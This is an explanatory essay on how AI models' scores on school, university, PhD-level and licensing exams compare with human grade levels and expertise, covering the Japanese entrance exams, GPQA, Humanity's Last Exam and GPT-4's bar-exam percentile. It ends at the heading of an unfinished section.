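The team gave up on admission that November. Noriko Arai, a professor at the institute, told reporters that AI was bad at questions requiring it "to grasp meaning in a broad spectrum" (The Japan Times, 2016). The project had prepared the exam papers as annotated text, with marks for underlined passages and diagrams, so a program didn't have to read a printed page. But some subjects rely heavily on pictures. Takami, Sekine and Miyao (2025), in *Evaluating Local LLMs on Japanese National University Entrance Examination Dataset*, reused five years of these exam papers and found that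 only 3 of the 95 physics questions didn't need a picture.

The Tokyo company LifePrompt now tests ChatGPT every year on the successor to that national exam. ChatGPT's score rose from 66% in 2024 to 91% in 2025 and 97% in 2026, according to IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan’s university entrance exams*. Its weakest subject in 2026 was Japanese, at 90% (Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects*).

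ChatGPT has also passed the University of Tokyo's own exam. Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026) reports that it scored 503 out of 550 for science, compared with 453 for the best human candidate. Teachers from a large cram school marked the written answers. In mathematics it got all 120 points, up from 38 a year earlier. So in 2025 ChatGPT could score 91% on the national exam and still fail badly at the university's mathematics, which few people would have predicted from its national score.

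### Grade labels and the answers of thousands of models

These results are all total scores. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) looked at single questions. Their data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public website that tested openly available models, and included 5,611 models' answers to 1,170 ARC questions and 4,359 models' answers to 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. ARC's questions come from third- to ninth-grade science exams in 12 U.S. states (*Multi-class Hierarchical Question Classification for Multiple Choice Science Exams*, 2019).

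They used the Rasch model to estimate how hard each question was for the models, then divided each benchmark into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest. The questions from each grade were spread roughly evenly across all ten groups. If grades predicted difficulty for models, third-grade questions would have been concentrated in the easiest groups.

On ARC, difficulty for models had a weak positive correlation with grade and with every other human measure, including experts' ratings of how hard the questions were. On MMLU-Pro, which distinguishes high-school from college subjects, most of the correlations were near zero or negative. (These are rank correlations, which are 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.)

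One third-grade question describes a rolling ball being pushed in the direction it is already moving. The right answer is that the ball speeds up. This question was among the hardest tenth of ARC questions for the models, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about how a dam can harm a river was among the easiest tenth.

MMLU-Pro has similar cases. A high-school statistics question in the hardest tenth asks how many voters a pollster must survey for a given margin of error. The formula gives 1,536.64, which must be rounded up to 1,537, but 1,536 is also among the ten options. A college question in the easiest tenth is about an enzyme that moves a nitrogen group from one molecule to another. The answer is "transferase", a term that students must learn but that probably appears many times in a model's training text.

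Some other human measures did better than grade, though none did so consistently:

| Benchmark | Measure | Correlation with difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | Length of the answer | 0.56 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | Number of reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | Length of the question | 0.42 |
| MATH | Number of reasoning steps | −0.08 |
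| MMLU-Pro | Length of the answer | −0.28 |

The 0.56 correlation is the highest for any human measure on any of the benchmarks, although a summary in the paper's appendix omits it. The measure is answer length, which is at best indirect evidence of how hard people find a problem.

### What the grade labels don't record

The order of difficulty is reliable for this group of models. When Kordi and colleagues repeated the estimates with a random quarter of the models, the new order had a correlation of at least 0.998 with the original. But the leaderboard had mostly small models and no commercial ones such as GPT-4, so the order may be different for the strongest models.

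A more serious problem is that a grade label shows which exam a question came from, not how many pupils answered it correctly. Every exam needs some questions that most pupils can answer and some that only the best can, so the hardest fourth-grade questions may well be harder than the easiest eighth-grade ones, even for children.

As a hypothetical example, suppose questions come equally from grades three to nine, and pupils gain 0.3 units of ability a year on the Rasch scale. Each exam is aimed at its own grade, and question difficulty within each exam has a standard deviation of one unit. The correlation between a question's grade and its difficulty for pupils would be about 0.51. If the correlation between difficulty for pupils and difficulty for models were 0.5, and grade added no further information, the correlation between grade and difficulty for models would be about 0.26. A weak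 result like the one on ARC is therefore compatible with a fair amount of agreement between models and pupils on which questions are hard.

The choice of questions probably weakened the correlations further. The leaderboard used ARC's "Challenge" set, from which the Allen Institute had removed any question that either of two simple programs could answer. It also used only the problems in the highest of MATH's five difficulty levels. Both choices narrow the range of difficulty, which makes any relation harder to detect.

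### Averages and single questions

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compares models' errors with how hard people expect questions to be. Participants judged how likely people were to fail tasks that included sums of up to 100 digits, anagrams, geography and science questions. The researchers used these judgments to place thousands of questions on a scale from 0 to 100. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2.

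The models made more errors as the expected difficulty rose, and the correlation was high for almost every model and task. But they also failed at very easy questions. The researchers describe models that can add 50-digit numbers but fail when asked to add 3,913 and 92. No LLaMA model reached 60% even at the easiest level. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly at medium and hard questions, and it was nearly error-free only on the easier half of the science questions. The error rates are out of date, since the models date from 2023 or earlier, but the pattern is a reason not to assume that a model that can answer hard questions will always answer easy ones correctly.

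These difficulty scores still record how hard people expect questions to be. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) used medical students' actual success rates and tested much stronger models. Across more than 3,200 text-only questions in each of two exams, difficulty for students and difficulty for models had a correlation of 0.32 in one exam and 0.33 in the other. In the first exam, at most 30% of students correctly answered each of the 128 hardest questions, and at least two of the top models missed each of 93 questions. Only 12 questions were on both lists, compared with about four if the two kinds of difficulty were unrelated.

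A correlation of about 0.3 may look incompatible with the high correlations that Zhou and colleagues found, but they calculated theirs from averages. They sorted the questions for each task into 30 groups by expected difficulty and compared the groups' success rates. Averaging removes most of the variation between single questions. If the correlation for single questions is r and each group has n questions, the correlation for the group averages is roughly

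r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/n)

The science task had 1,544 questions, or about 50 in each group. With r = 0.3 and n = 50, the formula gives 0.91. A teacher who knows how hard pupils find the questions could therefore predict fairly well that a model will do worse on a hard batch of 50 than on an easy one. But difficulty for pupils would explain only 9% of the variation in the model's performance between single questions.

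Zhou and colleagues also covered a far wider range of difficulty than a school exam does. One-digit and hundred-digit sums differ much more in difficulty than third-grade and ninth-grade science questions do. A correlation of 0.8 over a wide range falls to about 0.32 over a range a quarter as wide, all else being equal. Human difficulty can therefore predict a model's average results well across a wide range, even if it poorly predicts results on particular questions from neighbouring grades.

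Strong models also make too few mistakes to show a clear order of difficulty. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, used 15 fraction questions that 536 middle-school students had answered. They asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash to predict a typical student's answers, but its order of difficulty correlated with the students' at only 0.24, which is hard to distinguish from zero on 15 questions. When the prompt listed the skills that an imaginary student had and lacked, the correlation rose to between 0.86 and 0.90. Gemini could evidently use information about what makes fractions hard for children, but it showed little sign of doing so without the list.

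The same paper cites an earlier study in which the much weaker GPT-3.5 reached 0.87 on a different test without any such help. It also cites another study that placed strong models between the 95th and 99th percentiles of American pupils on national mathematics and reading tests. These models outscored most pupils in every grade tested, so no single grade describes them.

### Asking a model how hard a question is

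A developer without pupils' results might ask a model to rate the difficulty of questions. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) tested this by having ten models rate 1,031 questions from Brazil's national high-school exam from 1 to 10. The exam's official difficulty figures come from students' answers, so the study measures how well models judge difficulty for students, not which questions the models themselves would get wrong.

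The best model's ratings correlated with the official difficulty at 0.37. On average, every model rated the questions too easy, most models by about one point and OpenAI's o3 by about three. Giving every question the average rating would have produced a typical error of 1.19 points, smaller than any model's, but would not have distinguished easy questions from hard ones. The researchers translated the exam into English and replaced its pictures with written descriptions, which probably made the task harder for the models.

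*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness on American college-admission tests, English reading tests and medical exams. More capable models didn't reliably judge difficulty better: GPT-5's ratings had an average correlation of 0.34 with difficulty for students, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. The models' ratings also agreed more with each other than with the students' results. Estimates based on the models' own wrong answers matched difficulty for students even less well than the ratings did. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found that a newer model, GPT-5.4, still tended to rate questions too easy on a large reading and writing test.

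### What "grade school" means on GSM8K

GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a collection of about 8,500 "grade school" word problems. In one of them, Scotland has 220 castles, 40% are ruins and half the ruins are unmanned, and the task is to find the number of unmanned ruins. The label describes the content of the problems, which require basic arithmetic and a few steps of reasoning but no advanced mathematics. A score of 90% is reasonable evidence of how a model will do on new problems in the same style.

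The 90% can't be converted into a grade, because the label doesn't come from a norm group of pupils. It also doesn't show which problems the model missed. The number of steps in a problem is a better clue, since it correlates with difficulty for the models at 0.49. Some apparent failures are due to errors in the answer key. Kordi and colleagues found five wrong answers in the key among the roughly 130 problems that were hardest for models. If a model misses only a handful of problems, errors like these could account for many of them.

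A school grade also implies that a pupil can still do the work of earlier grades. Kordi and colleagues looked for something similar in models by training them on one difficulty group at a time and testing them on the others. The models improved mostly on questions close in difficulty to the training questions. On BBH, training on the hardest questions made a Qwen model worse at easy ones. On GSM8K, Qwen models improved somewhat across difficulty levels, but Llama models improved little in most groups.

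A model that can solve grade-school problems may not be good at marking pupils' work. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models scored children's short written answers. How hard a question was for people to score had no detectable effect on how well the models scored it, and some of the questions people found easiest to score were the hardest for the models.

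## From "high-schooler" to "PhD-level": the education ladder for AI models

People in the AI industry also describe successive models as a single pupil moving up through the education system, from preschool to a doctorate. The two best-known of these ladders date from 2024, and both gave PhD level as the next stage. Models have since matched or beaten PhD holders on several hard tasks, in some cases sooner than the ladders implied. But they still fail some tasks that nearly any adult can do, which nobody would expect from a pupil who had completed every earlier stage.

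### Two ladders that disagree

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-schooler. He based the first two labels on what had impressed people about each model, not on a test, and asked at what age a child would have impressed them in the same way. GPT-2 had produced a nearly coherent story about unicorns, picked from many attempts, but could barely count to five. The label for GPT-4 had stronger support because the model outscored the vast majority of high-school students on college admission tests. Aschenbrenner called such comparisons "difficult and flawed" but informative.

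Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave a different sequence at Dartmouth College in June 2024. Digital Trends quotes her comparing GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, and predicting PhD-level intelligence "for specific tasks" in the next couple of years. When the interviewer asked for a date, she answered "A year and a half, let's say", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*. Aschenbrenner had compared GPT-3 to an elementary schooler, and even his label for the weaker GPT-2 was older than Murati's toddler.

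Her qualification about specific tasks soon began to disappear. *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future* (Golec, 2024), the college's report of the event, kept it, but a post on X that Digital Trends reproduced said only that the next generation would be PhD-level. A columnist in the student newspaper, The Dartmouth (2024), wished that the moderator had asked what "PhD-level intelligence" even means. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using it to talking to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything".

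People use the same label for different purposes. "This model outscored PhD holders on a named exam" reports a score that others can check. "The next model will be as capable as a PhD" is a forecast, so whoever makes it needs some reason to think the trend will continue. Altman's line is marketing. He names no exam or pass mark, so a customer can't tell what would count against it.

### The argument for the next rung

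Aschenbrenner based his forecast on growth in "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. He estimated that it grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude (tenfold increases) from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and he expected another three to six by the end of 2027, with a best guess of five. He also expected gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as letting a model use tools or reason step by step before it answers. He reasoned that if the first jump had taken models from preschool to high school, a second jump of the same size should take them past PhDs.

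He also compared progress to a child growing up at about three times the normal speed. The child goes from age 4 to 17 in four calendar years, which is 13 years of growth. Another 13 years of growth would make the child 30, around the age when many people have recently finished a doctorate.

This assumes that the rungs are evenly spaced, and the labels are too vague to show whether they are. By Aschenbrenner's figures, GPT-2 to GPT-3 took about two tenfold increases in effective compute, and GPT-3 to GPT-4 took roughly 2.5 to 4. An "elementary schooler" could be six or eleven. If GPT-3 was like a six-year-old, each tenfold increase added one year of childhood on the first step and three or four on the second, so progress was speeding up. If it was like an eleven-year-old, each added three and a half years on the first step and about two on the second, so progress was slowing down. If it was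 like a toddler, as Murati suggested, it would rank below GPT-2.

The ladder also changes what it measures partway up. Average scores on the tests behind mental age stop rising long before most people could finish a doctorate. Between high school and a doctorate, a person mostly gains deep knowledge of one narrow field, so the 13 years after age 17 don't simply continue the gains of the 13 years before.

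Using the ladder also means assuming that each rung includes the skills of the rungs below it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper from February 2026, criticises the similar habit of placing narrow AI, human-level AI and superintelligence along one line. Aschenbrenner knew that GPT-4's abilities were uneven but thought most of the gaps came from fixable limitations. Yet one of his own examples doesn't fit a ladder even for people. A computer science PhD student who didn't particularly like mathematics scored 40% on a set of competition problems for high-school students, while the best models of 2024 scored over 90%. Lawfare called the claim that GPT-4 was as smart as a bright high-schooler the first "leap of faith" in his argument.

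### The exam behind "PhD-level"

When developers back up the PhD label with a score, it usually comes from GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", which David Rein and colleagues released in November 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Experts in each subject wrote the questions, and other people then tried to answer them.

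*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts with or working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they identified in hindsight. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, although they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing would give 25%.

Most published model scores come from GPQA Diamond, a subset of the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. Because the questions were chosen this way, the original experts' score on Diamond is automatically 100% and the non-experts' score is very low. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* nevertheless shows the 65% and 34% figures beside the Diamond scores. A fair human baseline for Diamond needs new experts, and OpenAI recruited some in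 2024. It has since used an expert baseline of 70% for GPQA, while Aschenbrenner put PhDs in their own field at about 80%.

When a model became "PhD-level" depended on the baseline. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, had beaten the recruited experts on Diamond with a score of 77.3%. That was still below Aschenbrenner's figure. The older GPT-4o scored 50.6%, so much of the gap closed through the kind of fix Aschenbrenner had predicted. OpenAI added that the result did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve.

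o1's average also combined uneven scores of 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. Only its physics score passed 70%. Experts' scores may differ between subjects too, so its lower chemistry score doesn't prove that chemists would have beaten it.

No single expert earned the human score either, because each answered questions only in their own field. A physicist who took the whole test would get about 65% on physics and perhaps 34% on the other two subjects, which averages to 44% if the three subjects count equally. Claude 3 Opus already scored about 60% when Aschenbrenner wrote. A model could therefore score below the experts as a group but above what any one of them would have scored on the whole test.

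By 2026 the test no longer distinguished good models from each other. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page lists a top score of 95.45% on 1 September, nine questions short of perfect, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. Seventy of the page's 138 entries are above 80%, including some very cheap models. On Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra leads with 96.3%.

### How much of a doctorate GPQA covers

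In one GPQA question, the test-taker must work out how far apart two energy levels have to be for an experimenter to distinguish them, given how long each state lasts. In another, a chemist leaves the lab complaining that the compounds are "on top of each other". The correct answer is that the compounds have similar polarities, so the usual method failed to separate them. Both questions require knowledge of the field, and the second also requires some familiarity with how chemists talk. But the test-taker is given the question and four possible answers, one of which is correct.

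*What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (2025), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, proposed that a PhD-level system should be able to understand a well-presented research paper or talk in the field. Many doctoral programmes test this in an oral exam, where the student answers questions about a list of papers. The blogger tried it on GPT-5 with two recent papers about Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes. One paper proved that the algorithm was optimal and the other that it wasn't. GPT-5's answers were more technical than the blogger wanted, but good enough that it would probably have passed. A doctorate also requires original research, and the blogger had not managed to get any language model to make real progress on an open question.

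OpenAI's own benchmark, *FrontierScience*, showed a similar gap. It has a set of olympiad-style problems and a set of research sub-tasks. Doctoral candidates, postdocs and professors wrote the sub-tasks, each of which has a detailed marking scheme. GPT-5.2 scored 92% on GPQA and 77% on the olympiad set, but only 25% on the research set. Its GPQA score was therefore a poor guide to how well it would do on doctoral-level research tasks.

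### Wrong answers in the answer key

As models' scores on GPQA approached the maximum, researchers turned to harder question sets. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, and its makers intended it to be the final closed-ended academic test. Models' low scores on it seemed to show that they were still well short of expert level.

Errors in the exam account for some of those low scores. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physics faculty and graduate researchers at Yale and elsewhere to review questions in their own subfields. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed 98 of the exam's 202 text-only physics questions on every attempt. The reviewers attributed 86 of these failures to the question or the answer key and only 8 to the model. So at least 86 of the 202 questions (about 43%) were faulty,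 although experts had written them.

After the reviewers removed the faulty questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Their removal alone can account for the whole rise, since dropping 86 questions on which a model scores zero would raise 47.3% to about 82%. The corrected score may be slightly too high, because the reviewers checked only questions that the model kept getting wrong and would have missed any where its answer matched a wrong answer key.

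Automatic marking caused other errors. On PHYBench, a collection of problems up to olympiad level, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6). The answer key had √6P/18, which is equal, but the grading program gave the model no credit. On CritPt, a set of research-style challenges, the score rose from 32.3% to 87.5%, mostly because of better grading rather than repairs to the questions. Ansari and colleagues conclude that leading models can now solve a broad range of well-defined physics problems almost perfectly.

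### The objections of 2025

In August 2025, the biologist Claus Wilke argued that "PhD-level" was the wrong description. FlowingData quotes his argument that a PhD doesn't take exceptional intelligence. In his view, models at the time could not actually reason, reflect on their own work, or keep an accurate picture of a research topic as it develops. Most importantly, he argued, doctoral research takes place at the edge of human knowledge, where a researcher has to deal with facts few people have encountered or written about.

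Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in September 2025 that it was nonsense for competitors to call their systems "PhD intelligences" (Tangermann, *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious*). He accepted that the systems had some PhD-level capabilities, but said they weren't generally capable and could still make simple mistakes in high-school mathematics and counting. He also thought they lacked a great scientist's ability to notice a pattern in one subject and apply it in another.

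A third complaint is that the label overstates how much people with PhDs know, and that no actual PhD holder fits the description "a PhD-level expert in anything". A physicist may know no more than an undergraduate about areas of physics far from her own research, and many graduates would do badly if they retook their second-year exams without preparation. On GPQA, trained scientists scored only 34% on questions outside their fields.

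### What the results of 2026 changed

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes it as the first somewhat famous problem a language model had resolved. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) called it an incredible accomplishment, a year after finding that models had made no real progress on open questions. OpenAI released another 706 results in October.

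Then, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are spread out. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A group of independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs and confirmed it the next day.

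With these results, Wilke's main objection no longer holds, at least in mathematics, because nobody had written down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to copy. The results also meet a test that the neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested in Axios' *AI's flawed human yardstick* in 2024. He wanted to see AI beat people at completely new problems, excluding those where a model has data from humans solving roughly the same thing.

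It is less clear how much of the credit for the Riemann proof belongs to Claude alone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore evidence of what a model can do when working with an expert mathematician, somewhat like a doctoral student with a supervisor.

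A doctoral student also has to explain the result. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Hassabis's point about patterns from other subjects therefore remains unsettled. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. If so, Claude may have helped to find one of these, but mathematicians will need months to work out what the proof contains.

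In physics, the evidence that AI models work at PhD level is strong for calculation but weak for discovery. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists, which would typically take a world expert up to about a day each. One problem is to redo a published calculation about five-dimensional black holes in four dimensions. The solver has to find the original paper, adapt its equations and solve them numerically. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems without human hints. It still scored 92% without internet access, which suggests that it had memorised much of the relevant literature.

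These problems come close to a literal test of early PhD work, because supervisors often give such exercises to graduate students starting research. But Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems, in which known techniques extend a known result. Physicists also construct theories, decide which questions to ask and turn those questions into calculations, so a problem with a checkable answer appears only late in the process. As of October, AI agents working on their own had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, also notes that a problem can be as hard as research without testing whether a model can extend a theory. Wilke's objection therefore still partly applies to physics.

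Hassabis's objection is about consistency, so even an impressive proof can't answer it. He had already granted that models could reach PhD level at some things. His own example is now dated, since ChatGPT got full marks in mathematics on the University of Tokyo's entrance exam in 2026. But models can still fail at other easy tasks. Claude Fable 5 scores 93% on GPQA Diamond, but in July 2026 it solved only 3 of 85 visual problems, such as counting the separate regions in an image. People averaged 96% on the same problems.

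Defenders of the models reply that we shouldn't ask more of machines than of people. A 2026 comment in *Nature*, summarised in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, argues that we judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and that no single test is decisive. The argument seems right about single mistakes, since a mathematician who adds up a restaurant bill wrongly still deserves her doctorate. But a few conversations are enough to judge a person only because human abilities usually go together, and a model's may not, as scores of 93% on one test and 4% on another suggest.

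### How well the ladder forecast

As predictions about difficult, well-defined tasks, the ladders did well:

| Forecast | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Murati, June 2024: PhD-level at specific tasks in about 18 months | o1 beat recruited PhD holders on GPQA Diamond three months later |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024: models will master GPQA within a generation or two | o1 beat the experts in 2024, and scores passed 90% in late 2025 |
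| Aschenbrenner, 2024: models will probably outperform PhDs and the best experts in a field by the end of 2027 | Already plausible for physics calculations; a model has also settled a famous conjecture in mathematics |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024: models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Still open |

More cautious forecasters did worse. The columnist in The Dartmouth had doubted that progress would continue at the same pace without major breakthroughs in energy and computing power. According to Williams, Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong track records had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the million-dollar problems by the end of 2026.

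The education ladder deserves little credit for Aschenbrenner's forecast, which he based on trends in computing power and test scores. He could have numbered the models from one to four and made the same forecast. Murati gave GPT-3 a very different age and still made a PhD the next level. The school labels added a suggestion about what else a model at each level could do, and that was the least reliable part. For example, a reader who took "PhD-level" literally would have wrongly expected Fable 5 to be able to count regions in an image.

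In other ways the label now understates what models can do. Very few people with a doctorate ever settle a famous open problem. Chandra and colleagues don't believe any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems, which range from fluid flow to quantum gravity. "PhD-level" also gives a badly wrong idea of time and cost. FlowingData joked that a PhD assistant would answer your question with more questions and come back after five to seven years with something that might be correct. Astra's physics answers cost less than $3 each on average.

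## Licensing exams and professional work

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, which American law graduates take to become lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. GPT-4 almost certainly passed, but the percentile seems to come from comparing it with an unusually weak group of candidates. Compared with people who passed the exam, GPT-4 was about average. Even a correct percentile would be poor evidence that a model can do a lawyer's work, because the exam tests only a few of the skills the job requires.

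### GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam

The Uniform Bar Examination gives half of its 400 points for multiple-choice questions and half for essays. The ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reported that GPT-4 scored 297, above Arizona's high pass mark of 273.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, tried to trace the percentile. The exam's publisher doesn't release percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for this one. It does match an unofficial conversion from an Illinois chart for February 2019. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. GPT-4's estimated percentile falls as the comparison group gets stronger:

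| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| Candidates who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

The last two rows are estimates from a bell curve. Martínez took the published average for first-time candidates on the multiple-choice half and assumed the same average for the essays. He took the spread for each half from the published July multiple-choice scores, and worked out the spread of total scores from pass rates in New York. For people who passed, he removed all scores below 270, the most common pass mark. (His abstract gives the 48th percentile for this group, but in his tables that figure belongs to a score of 300, slightly above GPT-4's.)

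The right comparison group for GPT-4's bar exam score depends on the claim. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as favouring first-time candidates, or only those who passed if the point is to compare GPT-4 with an actual lawyer.

The 15th percentile for essays is probably a little too low. Martínez assumed that everyone with an essay score below 135 had failed, but a candidate can make up for weak essays with strong multiple-choice answers. If scores on the two halves correlate at 0.7, GPT-4's essays would rank at about the 20th percentile of those who passed.

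The essay score is also doubtful. The researchers who graded GPT-4's essays were lawyers, but they reported no formal marking scheme or training in bar-exam grading. They compared its answers with sample "good" answers from Maryland, whose scores are unknown. They later gave blinded samples to independent lawyers, who marked them at least as highly. Martínez calculates that if the true essay score were nine points lower, GPT-4 would fall below the 5th percentile of licensed lawyers on the essay half. It would still have passed the exam comfortably.

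Martínez reproduced the original result on the multiple-choice half almost exactly, but prompting made a large difference. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the questions right with only an instruction and 79.5% when the prompt included worked examples. Those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles among people who passed.

### Why an exam works for people

A licensing exam tests only a few of the skills that make up expertise, but it can still be useful because those skills are correlated. Bar examiners, for example, don't watch candidates interview a client or negotiate a settlement. However, a candidate who writes good answers about contract law has usually spent years in law school, where she also learned to find cases, read documents closely and meet deadlines. Talent, effort and practice improve many of these skills together.

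Suppose that candidates' exam scores have a correlation of 0.7 with a skill the exam doesn't test, such as advising clients. If both follow bell curves, candidates who score two standard deviations above the mean on the exam should average 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 standard deviations above the mean on the skill. Individuals will vary around that figure with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.7²), or about 0.7. So roughly two thirds of these candidates will be between 0.7 and 2.1 standard deviations above the mean at advising clients, and about 97% will be better at it than the average candidate, which makes the exam score alone a fairly safe basis for an employer's judgment.

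The 0.7 figure describes the candidates rather than the exam. If the correlation were zero, the same high scorer would be as likely to be below average as above average at advising clients. There is no reason to apply the candidates' correlation or their average to a program that never went to law school, because it may have learned exam answers from a huge amount of legal text without learning anything about clients.

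GPT-4's other results already showed that its skills weren't correlated the way a person's would be. According to Martínez, OpenAI placed it between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on a college-level English literature exam for high-school students. Few people would expect someone near the 90th percentile on an exam that is half essays to score so low.

Martínez also doubts that the bar exam is a good measure of human lawyers. It covers general principles instead of any one state's law, and lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions in their work. Candidates have little reason to aim much above the pass mark, so a very high percentile means less than it would on a college admission test. A model has also absorbed so much text that it is in effect taking a closed-book exam as an open-book one.

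### From medical knowledge to patients

A written medical question usually gives the symptoms that matter, but a doctor has to find them by questioning a patient, who may forget one or mention it only when leaving. Medical students practise this for years, so doctors who know the textbook can usually question a patient too.

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether the same holds when members of the public consult a language model. The models working alone were far better at naming the condition than people were when using them. *MedDialBench* (2026), a test of diagnosis with uncooperative simulated patients, cites the paper.

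A result like this doesn't show that the model lacks medical knowledge. The user may leave out a symptom or ignore a correct suggestion, and some of the blame then belongs to the user. But doctors have the same patients, and dealing with them is part of the job. The label "doctor-level" invites people to assume that a model can do it too. (Trials with biology novices raise a similar problem, since a model may know a laboratory method without being able to get a beginner through it.)

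### Work samples judged by professionals

Testers can give models the work itself instead of relying on exam correlations. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) did this for 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the U.S. economy. The OpenAI researchers recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and the professional's finished product, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or design drawing.

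For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the professional's work with the models' without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts judged 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, to be as good as the professional's or better. The blinding wasn't perfect, since OpenAI's models often used long dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

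A score near 50% suggests parity with experts only on the tasks tested, which cover part of what experts do. Each request explains the job fully, and the model gets one attempt. The researchers left out work that depends on talking to other people, on specialised company software or on a lot of unwritten knowledge. A professional who can write a good report can usually also find out what it should be about, but GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length and it had to work out more for itself.

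The win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. Other experts reviewed the work on which GPT-5 had lost to the professional and rated about 29% of it unfit for use. This includes roughly 3% rated catastrophic, a category for failures such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In another 23% of ratings, the experts preferred GPT-5's version, which is less surprising given that human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

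Checking a model's work, and redoing it when it falls short, takes up most of the time the model saves. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times as fast as the professionals, but experts needed 109 minutes on average to review each piece and had to do the task themselves if the result wasn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that, after counting review and rework, using GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 times as fast.

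### Whole freelance projects

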